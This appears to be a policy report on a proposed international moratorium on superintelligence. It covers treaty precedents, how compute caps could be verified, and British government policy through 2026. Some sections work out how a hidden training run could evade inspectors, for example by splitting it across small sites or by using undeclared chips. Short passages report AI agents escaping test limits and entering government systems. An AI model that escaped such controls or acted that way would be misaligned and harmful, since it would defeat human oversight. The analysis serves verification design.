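Supporters of a moratorium can take some comfort from the first column. Nobody owns a superintelligence, so no army would have to surrender one and no inspector would have to count stockpiles. States have occasionally banned a weapon before any army depended on it. In 1995, when only a few prototypes existed, they agreed a protocol against lasers designed to blind soldiers. Critics can answer that people banned gas and mines after seeing the injuries they caused, and that a danger nobody has witnessed arouses less feeling. The laser ban weakens that answer slightly, but armies gave up little by it, since they could still use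 lasers to find ranges and guide bombs.

How much states want a weapon is a better guide to whether they will give it up than how visible it is. States banned landmines even though stockpiles are easy to hide, and the treaty held well until its members felt threatened. Chemical weapons were of little use to countries with nuclear ones. The INF Treaty left both superpowers with thousands of warheads on submarines, bombers and longer-range missiles. The states that valued nuclear weapons most either kept them or stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

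Lord Hunt would reply that superintelligence differs from all of these because its owner could lose control of it. This is his best argument, and none of the arms treaties tests it, because the weapons they covered mainly threatened people other than their owners. CFCs did harm the countries that made them, and those countries gave them up. But governments accepted the science on ozone within a few years, whereas they do not yet agree on the risk of losing control of AI.

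Specialised AI could make a ban on superintelligence tolerable by serving as a substitute. If it can deliver most of the new medicines and economic growth expected from superintelligence, governments would give up less by accepting a ban, just as chemical companies gave up less once they had other products to sell. Specialised AI would not satisfy a government that wants superintelligence to dominate its rivals.

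A treaty on superintelligence would also need a stricter exit clause than those in the treaties Lord Hunt admires. The INF Treaty and the Ottawa Treaty, which five states have left, both required six months' notice. That was tolerable when a state that left still had to build factories and missiles. A government leaving an AI treaty might already have the chips, staff and trained model it needed to start, so the other members would have to learn of its preparations well before it gave notice.

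## Checking that a moratorium is being kept

Lord Tarassenko told the Lords in January that a moratorium would be "unenforceable". He said he had reached this view after talking to colleagues at AISI and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre for AI. Lord Markham thought superintelligence was "much easier to hide" than a nuclear weapons programme. Even Lord Strasburger, who supports a moratorium, expected it to be harder to enforce than to agree.

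Training a frontier model today also takes massive infrastructure that other countries can see. Whether Lord Markham's comparison holds therefore depends on how small a dangerous training run could become and whether inspectors can find the infrastructure that remains visible.

### Chips, buildings and people

Chips are the best place to start, because few companies can make them. Scher and colleagues note that the American company Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, that TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and that two or three companies dominate production of the specialised memory. Inspectors could count chips as they leave a few factories and follow each one to the data centre that installs it. In this respect chips are easier to control than uranium, which many countries mine. But China is building its own supply chain, and would have to let inspectors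 into its factories too.

Large data centres are also hard to conceal, because they take up a lot of land and electricity. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests looking for them in satellite and infrared images and in the records of companies that supply their other specialised parts. Inspectors could also compare a building with its design plans, as nuclear inspectors do, to check for hidden rooms full of chips.

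Once inspectors have found the chips, they must also determine what the chips are doing. A data centre can use the same hardware to run an existing model, which a moratorium might allow, or to train a new one. The operator could declare its work, and inspectors could rerun samples of it to see whether the results match. They could also measure power, heat and network traffic. A cruder method is to connect the chips with slow cables. With the methods of 2025, training requires chips to exchange far more data than answering users' questions does, so slow cables would make training impractical but still allow the chips to answer questions.

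A secret project also needs staff, some of whom may be frightened of what they are building. The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted would cancel confidentiality clauses that stop people from reporting violations and offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. They also considered cash rewards, but thought a government might see these as paying its citizens to betray it.

### The draft agreement

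Scher and colleagues presented their plan at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would make the main decisions by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body under a director-general would do the daily work. Britain could join but would have no vote unless the two founders gave it one, an awkward position for a country that Lord Hunt wants to take the lead.

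The limits use Nvidia's H100 chip as a unit of computing capacity. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The main rules are these:

1. Within 120 days, each member finds every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, places it in a declared facility and registers its chips. It updates the register at least every 90 days.
2. Owners give 14 days' notice before moving registered chips. A broken chip counts as a working one until it has been destroyed under supervision.
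3. Anyone planning a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP discloses the code and data, uses only approved techniques, and waits for written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on the site.
4. Nobody trains a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, or spends more than 10²³ on further training of a model that predates the agreement.

If a member suspects a hidden site, it can request a challenge inspection. The host country must open the site within 24 hours, and officials from another member may search vehicles leaving it in the meantime. No country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. But the Executive Council must approve each one by consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it. Scher and colleagues expect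 American and Chinese intelligence services to watch each other as well, but intelligence reports are not a substitute for inspecting a site in person.

A member accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer it. The Council could then order more monitoring, make the member give up chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could take "Protective Actions", which include sabotage by hacking, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres, even in countries that never joined. A member that did this would have to publish its reasons and stop once the danger had passed, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. A small state might take the threat of such action seriously, but it is much less believable against the United States or China, which have nuclear weapons and are the countries best able to build superintelligence.

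Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses that need further study, and accept that the political will for the agreement does not exist. They believe the agreement would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it in 2025, when they wrote it.

### How large a secret training run would be

A chip doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's peak speed, does about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days. A 90-day training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the proposed cap, would therefore need about 32,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts each, they would draw about 45 megawatts. A 90-day run at the cap, 10²⁴ FLOP, would need about 320 chips and less than half a megawatt.

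Newer chips reduce these figures. The B200, from Nvidia's next generation, has a peak of roughly 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second when it stores numbers in 16 bits, and about twice that when it uses 8 bits, as developers increasingly do. The table's figures for the B200 are also based on 40% of its peak, and on a power draw of about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling.

| Chip | Run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days | Run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days |
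|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 32,000 chips, 45 MW | 320 chips, 0.45 MW |
| B200, 16-bit | 14,300 chips, 29 MW | 143 chips, 0.29 MW |
| B200, 8-bit | 7,100 chips, 14 MW | 71 chips, 0.14 MW |

Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a data centre with the capacity of about 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about 1,000, and think that finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. Ten thousand H100s draw about 14 megawatts. The larger run draws well over that on the older chips, but about the same on B200s using 8-bit numbers, which puts it close to the limit of what outsiders could spot from its power use. Someone breaking the moratorium could reduce the power further by spreading the same run over a year instead of 90 days, which would need only about 1,800 B200s and 3.5 megawatts.

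A government could hide the smaller run on any of these chips. With 8-bit numbers, the run would fit in one of Nvidia's 72-chip racks, which is about the size of a large fridge. Satellites would not help inspectors find it, so they would have to rely on sales records or an informer.

Lord Markham is therefore wrong about the largest training runs if the developer is in a hurry, but he is right about runs near the cap. These smaller runs matter less for now, because a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would not be much more capable than models anyone can already download.

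### Better training methods

That would change as training became more efficient. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed to train a given model falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years. Outsiders could probably find a project training the model today, but probably not one training it then. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the compute needed falls severalfold each year, and possibly tenfold or more, though it warns that such estimates are very uncertain. If the yearly fall were tenfold, the drop to 10²⁴ FLOP would take two years.

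The limit on unmonitored clusters would also have to fall from 16 H100s now to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three to give the same protection. Governments would then be monitoring ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

Training at one leading company seems to have improved unusually fast in 2026. In November, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards,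 seven times as fast.

A lower loss does not prove that training needs less compute, since a company can also lower it by using more chips. gw (2026), an anonymous LessWrong commentator, argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of ordinary research and a store of unused compute all at once. If so, the sudden drop is unlikely to continue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement error, and that OpenAI admits it tested the models on a small amount of text. But he also quotes a METR employee who thinks that gains in compute efficiency are a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. To choose between these explanations, an inspector would need to know how much compute went into each model. If the METR employee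 is right, a cap would become ineffective sooner than the threefold estimate implies.

A cap might also slow the improvement. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that some methods help mainly in large training runs. In his hypothetical example, a new design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP but four times as efficient at 10²⁵. According to *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the research group MIT FutureTech attributes most of the past decade's gains in pretraining efficiency to such methods. Developers confined to runs below 10²⁴ FLOP would miss some of the benefit.

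An experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) is consistent with that. Patel and Han trained small models, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient in six years, which is slightly less than doubling each year. The cap might therefore last longer than the threefold estimate suggests, though private methods may have improved faster than public ones.

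### Gains after pretraining

A developer can also improve a model after pretraining, mainly through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a measure of capability and o3 scored 149. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning.

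The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would limit further training of older models to 10²³ FLOP, which is probably the easiest of their rules to break. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already used more than 10²⁴ FLOP in training, and many were free to download. Anyone could train one of these further on the 16 H100s that the agreement leaves unmonitored. At the speed they assume, the chips would reach 10²³ FLOP in about 73 days.

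Slow cables may not help much. During reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time producing answers for the developer to score, which looks like ordinary use. The limits don't apply at all to extra computation on each question, because it leaves the model's parameters unchanged.

### Many small sites and missing chips

The 16-chip limit depends on small clusters staying separate. On the same assumptions, 16 H100s would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Ten such clusters could do it in 73 days if they shared the work over the internet without losing speed, and would cost about $5 million at 2025 prices. The agreement prohibits networking them like this and researching ways to make it practical, but an inspector might never find the clusters. Baker, Kulp and colleagues accept that inspections are less effective when a developer splits training between small sites, though they expect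 whistleblowers and records of who has held each chip to remain useful.

Chips already in use are harder to trace than new ones. Scher and colleagues reject voluntary registration, because some owners would refuse and each great power would assume the other was hiding chips. They propose searching sales records, interviewing the technicians who build data centres and calling in the police where smuggling is suspected.

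Even a very accurate register might not be enough. Suppose a country owns a million H100s and declares 99% of them. The undeclared 1% is 10,000 chips, which could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 290 days. Other countries would probably find these chips if they were all in one place, but might not if the owner spread them over ten sites and training across sites worked well.

Destroying existing chips would remove this problem and make it much slower for a country to leave the agreement and build superintelligence openly. Scher and colleagues think rebuilding the infrastructure might take a decade or more. They chose to keep the chips so that people could keep using existing models. Keeping them makes the agreement easier to accept but gives less warning if a member breaks out.

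### Lower limits and a ban on research

One response to better methods is to keep lowering the limits. The director-general could do so immediately in an emergency, but the new limits would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved them. Either great power could refuse. If the limits kept falling, they would also eventually reach household computers.

That is one reason for the agreement's restrictions on research, which also cover the design of better AI chips. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in the riskiest organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are crucial, so tracking the staff is easier than tracking every computer.

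But Scher and colleagues admit that a small group working on a different kind of AI might need only ordinary hardware. Improvements in data would also be hard to police, because much of the work of collecting and cleaning data resembles what any software company does. If Patel and Han are right that most of the recent gains came from data, inspectors who looked mainly for new algorithms would miss most of the progress.

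The estimate of 5,000 also assumes that people do the research. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models were not obviously good enough to advance AI much by themselves, so checks could concentrate on training. It is no longer safe to assume this about existing models. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) concludes from METR's study of Anthropic that AI labour has already made research about twice as fast. A secret project would now need fewer people, and inspectors would have to check what existing models are working on as well as whether anyone is training new ones. Scher and colleagues did not know how hard that would be, and warned that it might become impossible if governments waited too long.

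OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a limit that would still apply as training came to need less compute. Each company would promise not to train a model below an agreed pretraining loss until it had become better at understanding and monitoring its models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on behalf of Anthropic but objected that pretraining loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning. A limit on loss alone would encourage companies to rely on reinforcement learning instead. It also could not be used to find a secret project, since testing a model requires having it. But inspectors could use it alongside a compute cap to check the developers they already know about.

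### The tools available now and their costs

Governments already have many of the simpler tools, such as satellites, sales records, cameras and inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, monitors nuclear sites with more than 1,400 surveillance cameras. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) expect such low-tech methods to be critical if governments need to verify compliance soon.

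Scher and colleagues think chips that could securely report their own use would take another two to five years to develop, and found no significant progress in the year after the estimate they rely on. Until then, inspectors would have to stay on site or make sure the chips were switched off. Nobody has tried the whole system between rival states, so its accuracy is unknown.

Outside scrutiny of AI companies is still mostly voluntary. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a September agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Anthropic went further by giving METR access to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative,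 to keep it from competitors. Although METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, readers have to trust its judgement, which rival governments would be unlikely to do.

The draft agreement solves that problem but has a serious drawback. The Technical Body would pass everything it learned to both the United States and China, so Beijing could learn how an American company trains its models. These secrets would be worth less while nobody could build a more powerful model, but they would regain their value if the agreement collapsed. The United States looks unlikely to consent for now. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) appeared in October, days after the President's summit with Xi.

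The checks would also intrude on people who have nothing to do with superintelligence. Inspectors could see training data that included medical or bank records, though the agreement would restrict copying and require their access to be logged. Researchers would have to explain their work to foreign officials. Scher and colleagues concede that a government could abuse these powers, but argue that superintelligence built without an agreement might leave one to ten people in control.

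Armed forces and intelligence agencies would be especially reluctant to admit foreign inspectors. Scher and Thiergart recommend building AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, which would make inspections less intrusive. The draft agreement allows less physical access and more automated checks at sensitive sites. That may be the only way to get military approval, but it would make those sites an obvious place for a government to cheat.

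## What the British government has done so far

Lord Hunt questioned ministers about superintelligence twice in the week of 26 January 2026, shortly before he wrote his article. They told him that existing regulators would deal with AI where people use it, while AISI studied the most advanced models. By December a new Prime Minister was warning of a "dangerous tipping point" and seeking an international agreement. But Britain still had no law on the most advanced models, and the government had not asked anyone to stop building them.

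### Ministers' answers in January and February

On 26 January Lord Hunt urged the government to start talking to other countries about safety controls. The minister agreed that working with them was critical, but the cooperation described in Hansard is technical and mostly about how to test AI. When another peer asked whether Britain was making full use of its power to bring countries together, the minister first cited the number of trade deals it had signed.

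The minister also told the House that "the vast majority of AI should be regulated at the point of use". Under this approach, the medicines regulator deals with AI in medical devices and the data protection regulator deals with AI that handles personal information. This works for a program that reads X-rays, because a specialist can check whether it reads them correctly. The approach is poorly suited to superintelligence, because people could lose control of a system while its developer was still training or testing it, before any hospital or bank used it. Lord Clement-Jones objected three days later that regulators could not work sector by sector on something more intelligent than they were.

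The phrase "vast majority" left room to treat a few very powerful models differently, as Labour had promised in 2024. Lord Clement-Jones pointed out that ministers had published no consultation or draft law in the eighteen months since. The minister would not speculate about legislation and promised to keep peers informed "should and when" the government consulted on it, which meant that even a consultation was no longer certain.

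Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied for the government in Lord Hunt's debate on 29 January. Lord Hunt had asked what plans ministers had for an international moratorium, but she did not use the word "moratorium". She described AISI's tests, a £15 million fund for research on aligning AI with human values, and a code of practice on cyber security. Lord Tarassenko had suggested giving AISI legal power to make companies open their models for testing. According to Hansard, she said that AISI's close collaboration with the laboratories was "the best way to proceed".

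She ended with the government's main argument against slowing down. She said Britain wanted to lead the world in developing and deploying AI, and that "this is the way that will keep us safest of all", because it matters who builds the models and the infrastructure. That is a reasonable argument against Britain stopping alone, since a country with no AI industry depends on those that have one, but it doesn't answer the case for an international moratorium, under which other countries would stop too.

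Baroness Berger raised the subject again on 3 February. She asked when the government would regulate AI, and wanted independent tests before and after release. Lord Leong, a government whip, answered that ministers would legislate "where necessary" but "without stifling innovation". Viscount Colville of Culross asked whether Britain might follow California in making developers publish an assessment of catastrophic risks before they release a model. Lord Leong replied by citing the government's investment in British AI companies and its plan to teach AI skills to 10 million people.

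Lord Leong also told peers that AISI tested frontier models "against clear red lines", including self-replication and deception (Hansard). He did not explain what would happen if a model crossed one, and AISI had no power to stop a company from training or releasing a model that did.

### The missing bill and a new Prime Minister

The parliamentary session ended in the spring without the promised bill. Shortly before it ended, one speaker complained in a debate published by Westminster Brief that the government had "stalled".

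Official policy had hardly changed by 4 June, even though Lord Hunt's article had appeared. That day, Baroness Lloyd answered another Lords debate, in which Lord Holmes raised the regulation of AI. According to Hansard (2026), she opened with AI's "transformative potential", from scientific innovation to economic growth, and then turned to the need to keep it secure. She had begun her January reply to Lord Hunt in nearly the same words.

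Andy Burnham became Prime Minister in July and gave AI a higher place in government. Kanishka Narayan, already a minister who answered MPs' questions on AI and business, became Minister for AI with the right to attend Cabinet. On 4 September, a Commons committee congratulated him in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), then asked about the OpenAI agents that had escaped the limits of a test in July. Incidents like this one gave the new government a reason its predecessor lacked in January to revisit the subject.

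In September, Burnham's government nevertheless rejected Alex Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence as the wrong approach. That month the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses, asked for broader but milder legislation. According to The News International's *UK Parliament urges comprehensive AI bill to tackle human rights threats* (2026), the committee wanted a comprehensive AI bill and a new statutory oversight system because it thought existing legislation could not manage the risks. Companies' duties would depend on how dangerous their systems were. The government replied on 20 November by stressing the role of existing specialist regulators, essentially repeating what it had told Lord Hunt ten months earlier.

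Burnham was more ambitious abroad, calling at the United Nations in September for "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI. A few hours earlier, Donald Trump had told the same meeting that he would resist attempts to rein in the technology, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. But Britain had not signed an existing declaration, led by Finland, that AI must remain under human control, Wingate (2026) reported on 22 September in *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*. Two months later, Burnham made the same principle the centre of his own policy.

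Part of the explanation may be that ministers had not decided what they wanted. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government was struggling in October to agree on how far its rules should go and which risks they should cover.

### The October amendment

The government came closest to a new law on AI developers on 19 October, when it proposed an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which sets security rules for essential services such as energy, water and health. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment is meant to find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Ministers would set the details later through regulations, after consulting the industry.

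Critics thought the power was much larger than that. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) wrote that ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and impose sanctions on those that refused. The bill could cover a developer if, for example, an energy company relied on its model, because the developer would then count as a critical supplier. Smith objected that ministers had introduced such a wide power late in the bill's passage, when Parliament had little time to examine it.

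The amendment would give Britain a legal right to test some models, which Lord Tarassenko asked for in January. But whether a model is covered would depend on who uses it. If Smith reads the amendment correctly, it would cover the imaginary London laboratory once a power station depended on the laboratory's programming assistant. The bill might not cover a more advanced model that the laboratory kept for its own research at all, even though many people expect superintelligence to emerge from such research.

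MPs identified the same weakness a month later. On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety. They included weak controls on how developers train models and use them internally before release, and the lack of any power to restrict or halt a model's deployment. The law also did not require developers to report incidents or let AISI see new models. The committee praised AISI but pointed out that it is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

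The committee recommended targeted laws, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. These proposals are close to the "targeted regulation" in Lord Hunt's article. But a power to halt the deployment of a dangerous model would not be a moratorium, because ministers would use it against one model at a time and the company could keep developing others.

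### Burnham's statement of 30 November

On Friday 27 November somebody attacked the computer systems of the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, and officials took services offline. The following Monday Burnham told the Liaison Committee, made up of Commons select committee chairs, that the speed and nature of the attack pointed to the use of AI. There was no evidence at that stage that anyone had taken personal data. He added that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

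These attacks are examples of misuse. Burnham then turned to loss of control, relying on a letter that the AI Security Institute (2026) had sent him the day before. According to the text he read out in the Liaison Committee's *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (2026), AISI had evidence that companies' use of AI to build their next models was speeding up development. It believed, while remaining "highly uncertain", that on the present course AI's abilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported that AISI also warned in the letter that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

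This went further than the December 2025 report that Lord Hunt had quoted, which treated a catastrophic loss of control as a worst case. AISI was now giving its view of where AI development was heading. It still did not estimate the probability of disaster, and "could" covers a wide range of likelihoods.

Burnham also went further than ministers had in January, when they told Lord Hunt that people still debated whether superintelligence was achievable. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Burnham warned of AI systems that "could build themselves without human control" and said that humans must always retain control over AI. He did not call for a halt. He also told MPs that he did not want to alarm anybody, and that AI could bring huge gains in health research and productivity within a decade.

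He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and offered AISI's help to other countries. The Budget had already set aside another £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The announcement does not break down the sum, so it is unclear how much will go to studying loss of control.

### The Manchester Compact

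Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety when its leaders meet there in November 2027. It has four elements:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks they know of, and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks. Burnham suggested that some might work inside the laboratories.
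4. AI serves good ends, such as science and medicine, and developers keep it away from people who would misuse it.

The first element comes closest to Lord Hunt's proposal. Read strictly, it would amount to a moratorium, because it would bar anyone from building an AI system that people cannot control, and nobody can yet show how to control a superintelligent one. Burnham did not draw that conclusion. He has not explained what a developer should do if it cannot meet the principle, or who would "step in". Stepping in could mean a government ordering a laboratory to stop, or an engineer switching off a faulty program.

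The London laboratory could comply with a lenient version of the compact by publishing an account of its risks, reporting its accidents and giving a desk to an outside expert. Its AI agents could still continue to design the next model with little human involvement, a process Burnham called dangerous.

The second and third elements are more concrete and probably easier to agree on. Shared reports and inspections could also help governments reach the common view of the danger that a moratorium would need. The fourth could be awkward for China. Burnham told MPs that developers should concentrate on getting models to good actors and not make them available to bad ones. But Chinese companies increasingly release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and developers cannot recall them once people have copied them.

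The compact has no text yet. AISI is to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami in December. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee that listed the ten gaps, asked whether the companies would accept the four principles, since Anthropic had recently removed much of the evidence from an outside evaluation of its work. Burnham said that some people at the companies, including Anthropic, had told him that somebody needed to intervene. Their comments were encouraging but did not commit the companies to anything.

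### International principles before a British bill

MPs also asked Burnham whether he would introduce an AI bill. He indicated that common international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He accepted that the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill did not fully deal with AI's wider problems. The government has set no timetable for a dedicated AI law.

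There is a sensible argument for seeking a G20 agreement before legislating in Britain. American and Chinese companies build most of the best models, largely beyond the reach of British law. If Britain legislated first, it might have to rewrite its rules to match what the G20 agreed, and companies would meanwhile face different duties in Britain and California.

But seeking an agreement before legislating at home weakens Britain's position in the negotiations. Burnham is asking other governments to make AI developers report incidents quickly and undergo independent checks, but no British law requires either. Some American states already require incident reports. When Britain wanted a landmine treaty in 1997, it restricted its own forces before the treaty was ready. Publishing a draft bill on reports and inspections would burden Britain much less than a unilateral halt, and would show other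 governments what it had in mind.

Waiting for the summit also makes a British law unlikely before 2028 unless the plan changes, which it may. Burnham conceded that governments might have to start putting safeguards in place before the leaders meet. Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, thought Burnham's timetable could shift dramatically, judging by his first four months in office.

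### Whether rules would cost growth

Lord Hunt writes that Britain can regulate the most powerful models without giving up growth. Ministers have never explicitly denied this, but they bring up investment and competitiveness whenever somebody proposes a new law. In January and February they cited more than £500 million for a unit that backs British AI companies, five "growth zones" for data centres, and £2 billion of spending on AI overall. These figures are not evidence that rules on frontier models would drive investors away.

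In the best estimate of what is at stake, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee uses figures from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, to report that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth over the next decade. The top of that range would mean up to £38 billion in extra output each year and an economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. By the same arithmetic, the bottom would mean about £12 billion a year and roughly £120 billion after ten years.

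Most of this gain would come from offices, factories and hospitals using AI, since few British companies build frontier models. A ban confined to superintelligence would therefore leave much of it untouched, as Lord Hunt supposes. More of the gain would be lost if the ban also covered automated research or limited the size of training runs, because businesses would then have to use models that improved slowly or not at all. Those measures are also the most likely to make a moratorium work. Neither Lord Hunt nor the ministers who answered him estimated how much of the gain depends on better models than today's.

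Smith offers some evidence that regulation delays access to new models. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the European Union. Smith blames regulatory friction. Britain had no law on frontier models at the time, so such a law cannot explain the 7%, although rules on privacy or online safety might. The European Union does have a general AI law, and its figure is four points higher. If the law accounts for all of that difference, it affects about one release in 25. That matters to a security company that needs the newest model to find flaws before criminals do, but the effect is small compared with the claims people make about regulation and growth.

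Lord Clement-Jones argued in January that growth and safety go together, because people will not adopt AI unless they are confident that somebody controls it. Ministers say much the same. Narayan told MPs after a visit to India that Britain would benefit from AI only "if people adopt it with trust", according to evidence published by UK Parliament. The committee agrees, and says that recent incidents, in which AI agents broke out of tests and entered government systems, have damaged that trust. It also hopes Britain could earn money by selling its AI testing expertise abroad. These arguments are plausible, but nobody has measured how much a stricter law would increase adoption.

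On 26 January, a Labour peer suggested to the minister that when everyone expects tighter rules, the lack of them can hold back innovation. The speaker who accused the government of stalling similarly complained that companies had to prepare for possibly heavy rules without knowing what they were. This is a good reason to publish the bill, but it applies equally to a mild bill, so it does little to support a moratorium.

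On this evidence, Lord Hunt is probably right about the targeted rules he describes near the end of his article. Requirements to report incidents and let inspectors in would cost a large developer little compared with training a model. He has not shown that a moratorium broad enough to stop companies from working towards superintelligence would also cost little. Its supporters would do better to acknowledge the cost and argue that the danger justifies it.

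### What he asked for and what followed

| What Lord Hunt wanted | Ministers' position in January and February 2026 | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition of the danger | AI carries risks, but people still debate whether superintelligence is achievable | The Prime Minister warns of a "dangerous tipping point" and a possible loss of control |
| International talks | Technical cooperation on testing, and general discussions with other countries | A plan for a G20 agreement on human control in November 2027 |
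| A halt to development | No plan announced | No plan, and the government has rejected a bill to ban superintelligence |
| Binding rules on the most powerful models | Promised in 2024, with no consultation or draft | No bill or timetable, though a pending amendment would let ministers inspect and test some developers' models |

Lord Hunt got most of the recognition he wanted, and talks have begun. In those talks, Burnham is seeking agreement on how companies should develop advanced AI, whereas Lord Hunt wanted them to stop until scientists and the public were satisfied.

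All of the changes came after Lord Hunt's article, but there is no evidence that it caused them. Baroness Lloyd's speech in June suggests that it had not altered policy by then. The clearest policy changes began after the change of Prime Minister and a summer of incidents involving AI agents. In the transcript published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham attributes his intervention to AISI and to conversations with the leading laboratories and other leaders. He credits Rishi Sunak, the Conservative Prime Minister who founded AISI, by name, but does not mention Lord Hunt or ControlAI. Byrne notes that the four principles echoed his committee's report of two weeks earlier.

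Politicians don't give a complete account of their own reasons, and campaigns often work by making an idea familiar before anyone in power adopts it. Lord Hunt's debate raised the subject with ministers when few parliamentarians were discussing it, and Baroness Foster, who spoke in it, later signed the letter asking Burnham to support a ban. Sobel was among the MPs at the Liaison Committee when Burnham made his statement. The campaign could have had some indirect influence through these links. But its main request was a ban, which the government had already turned down, and the policy Burnham announced is much closer to what AISI and Byrne's committee had told him.
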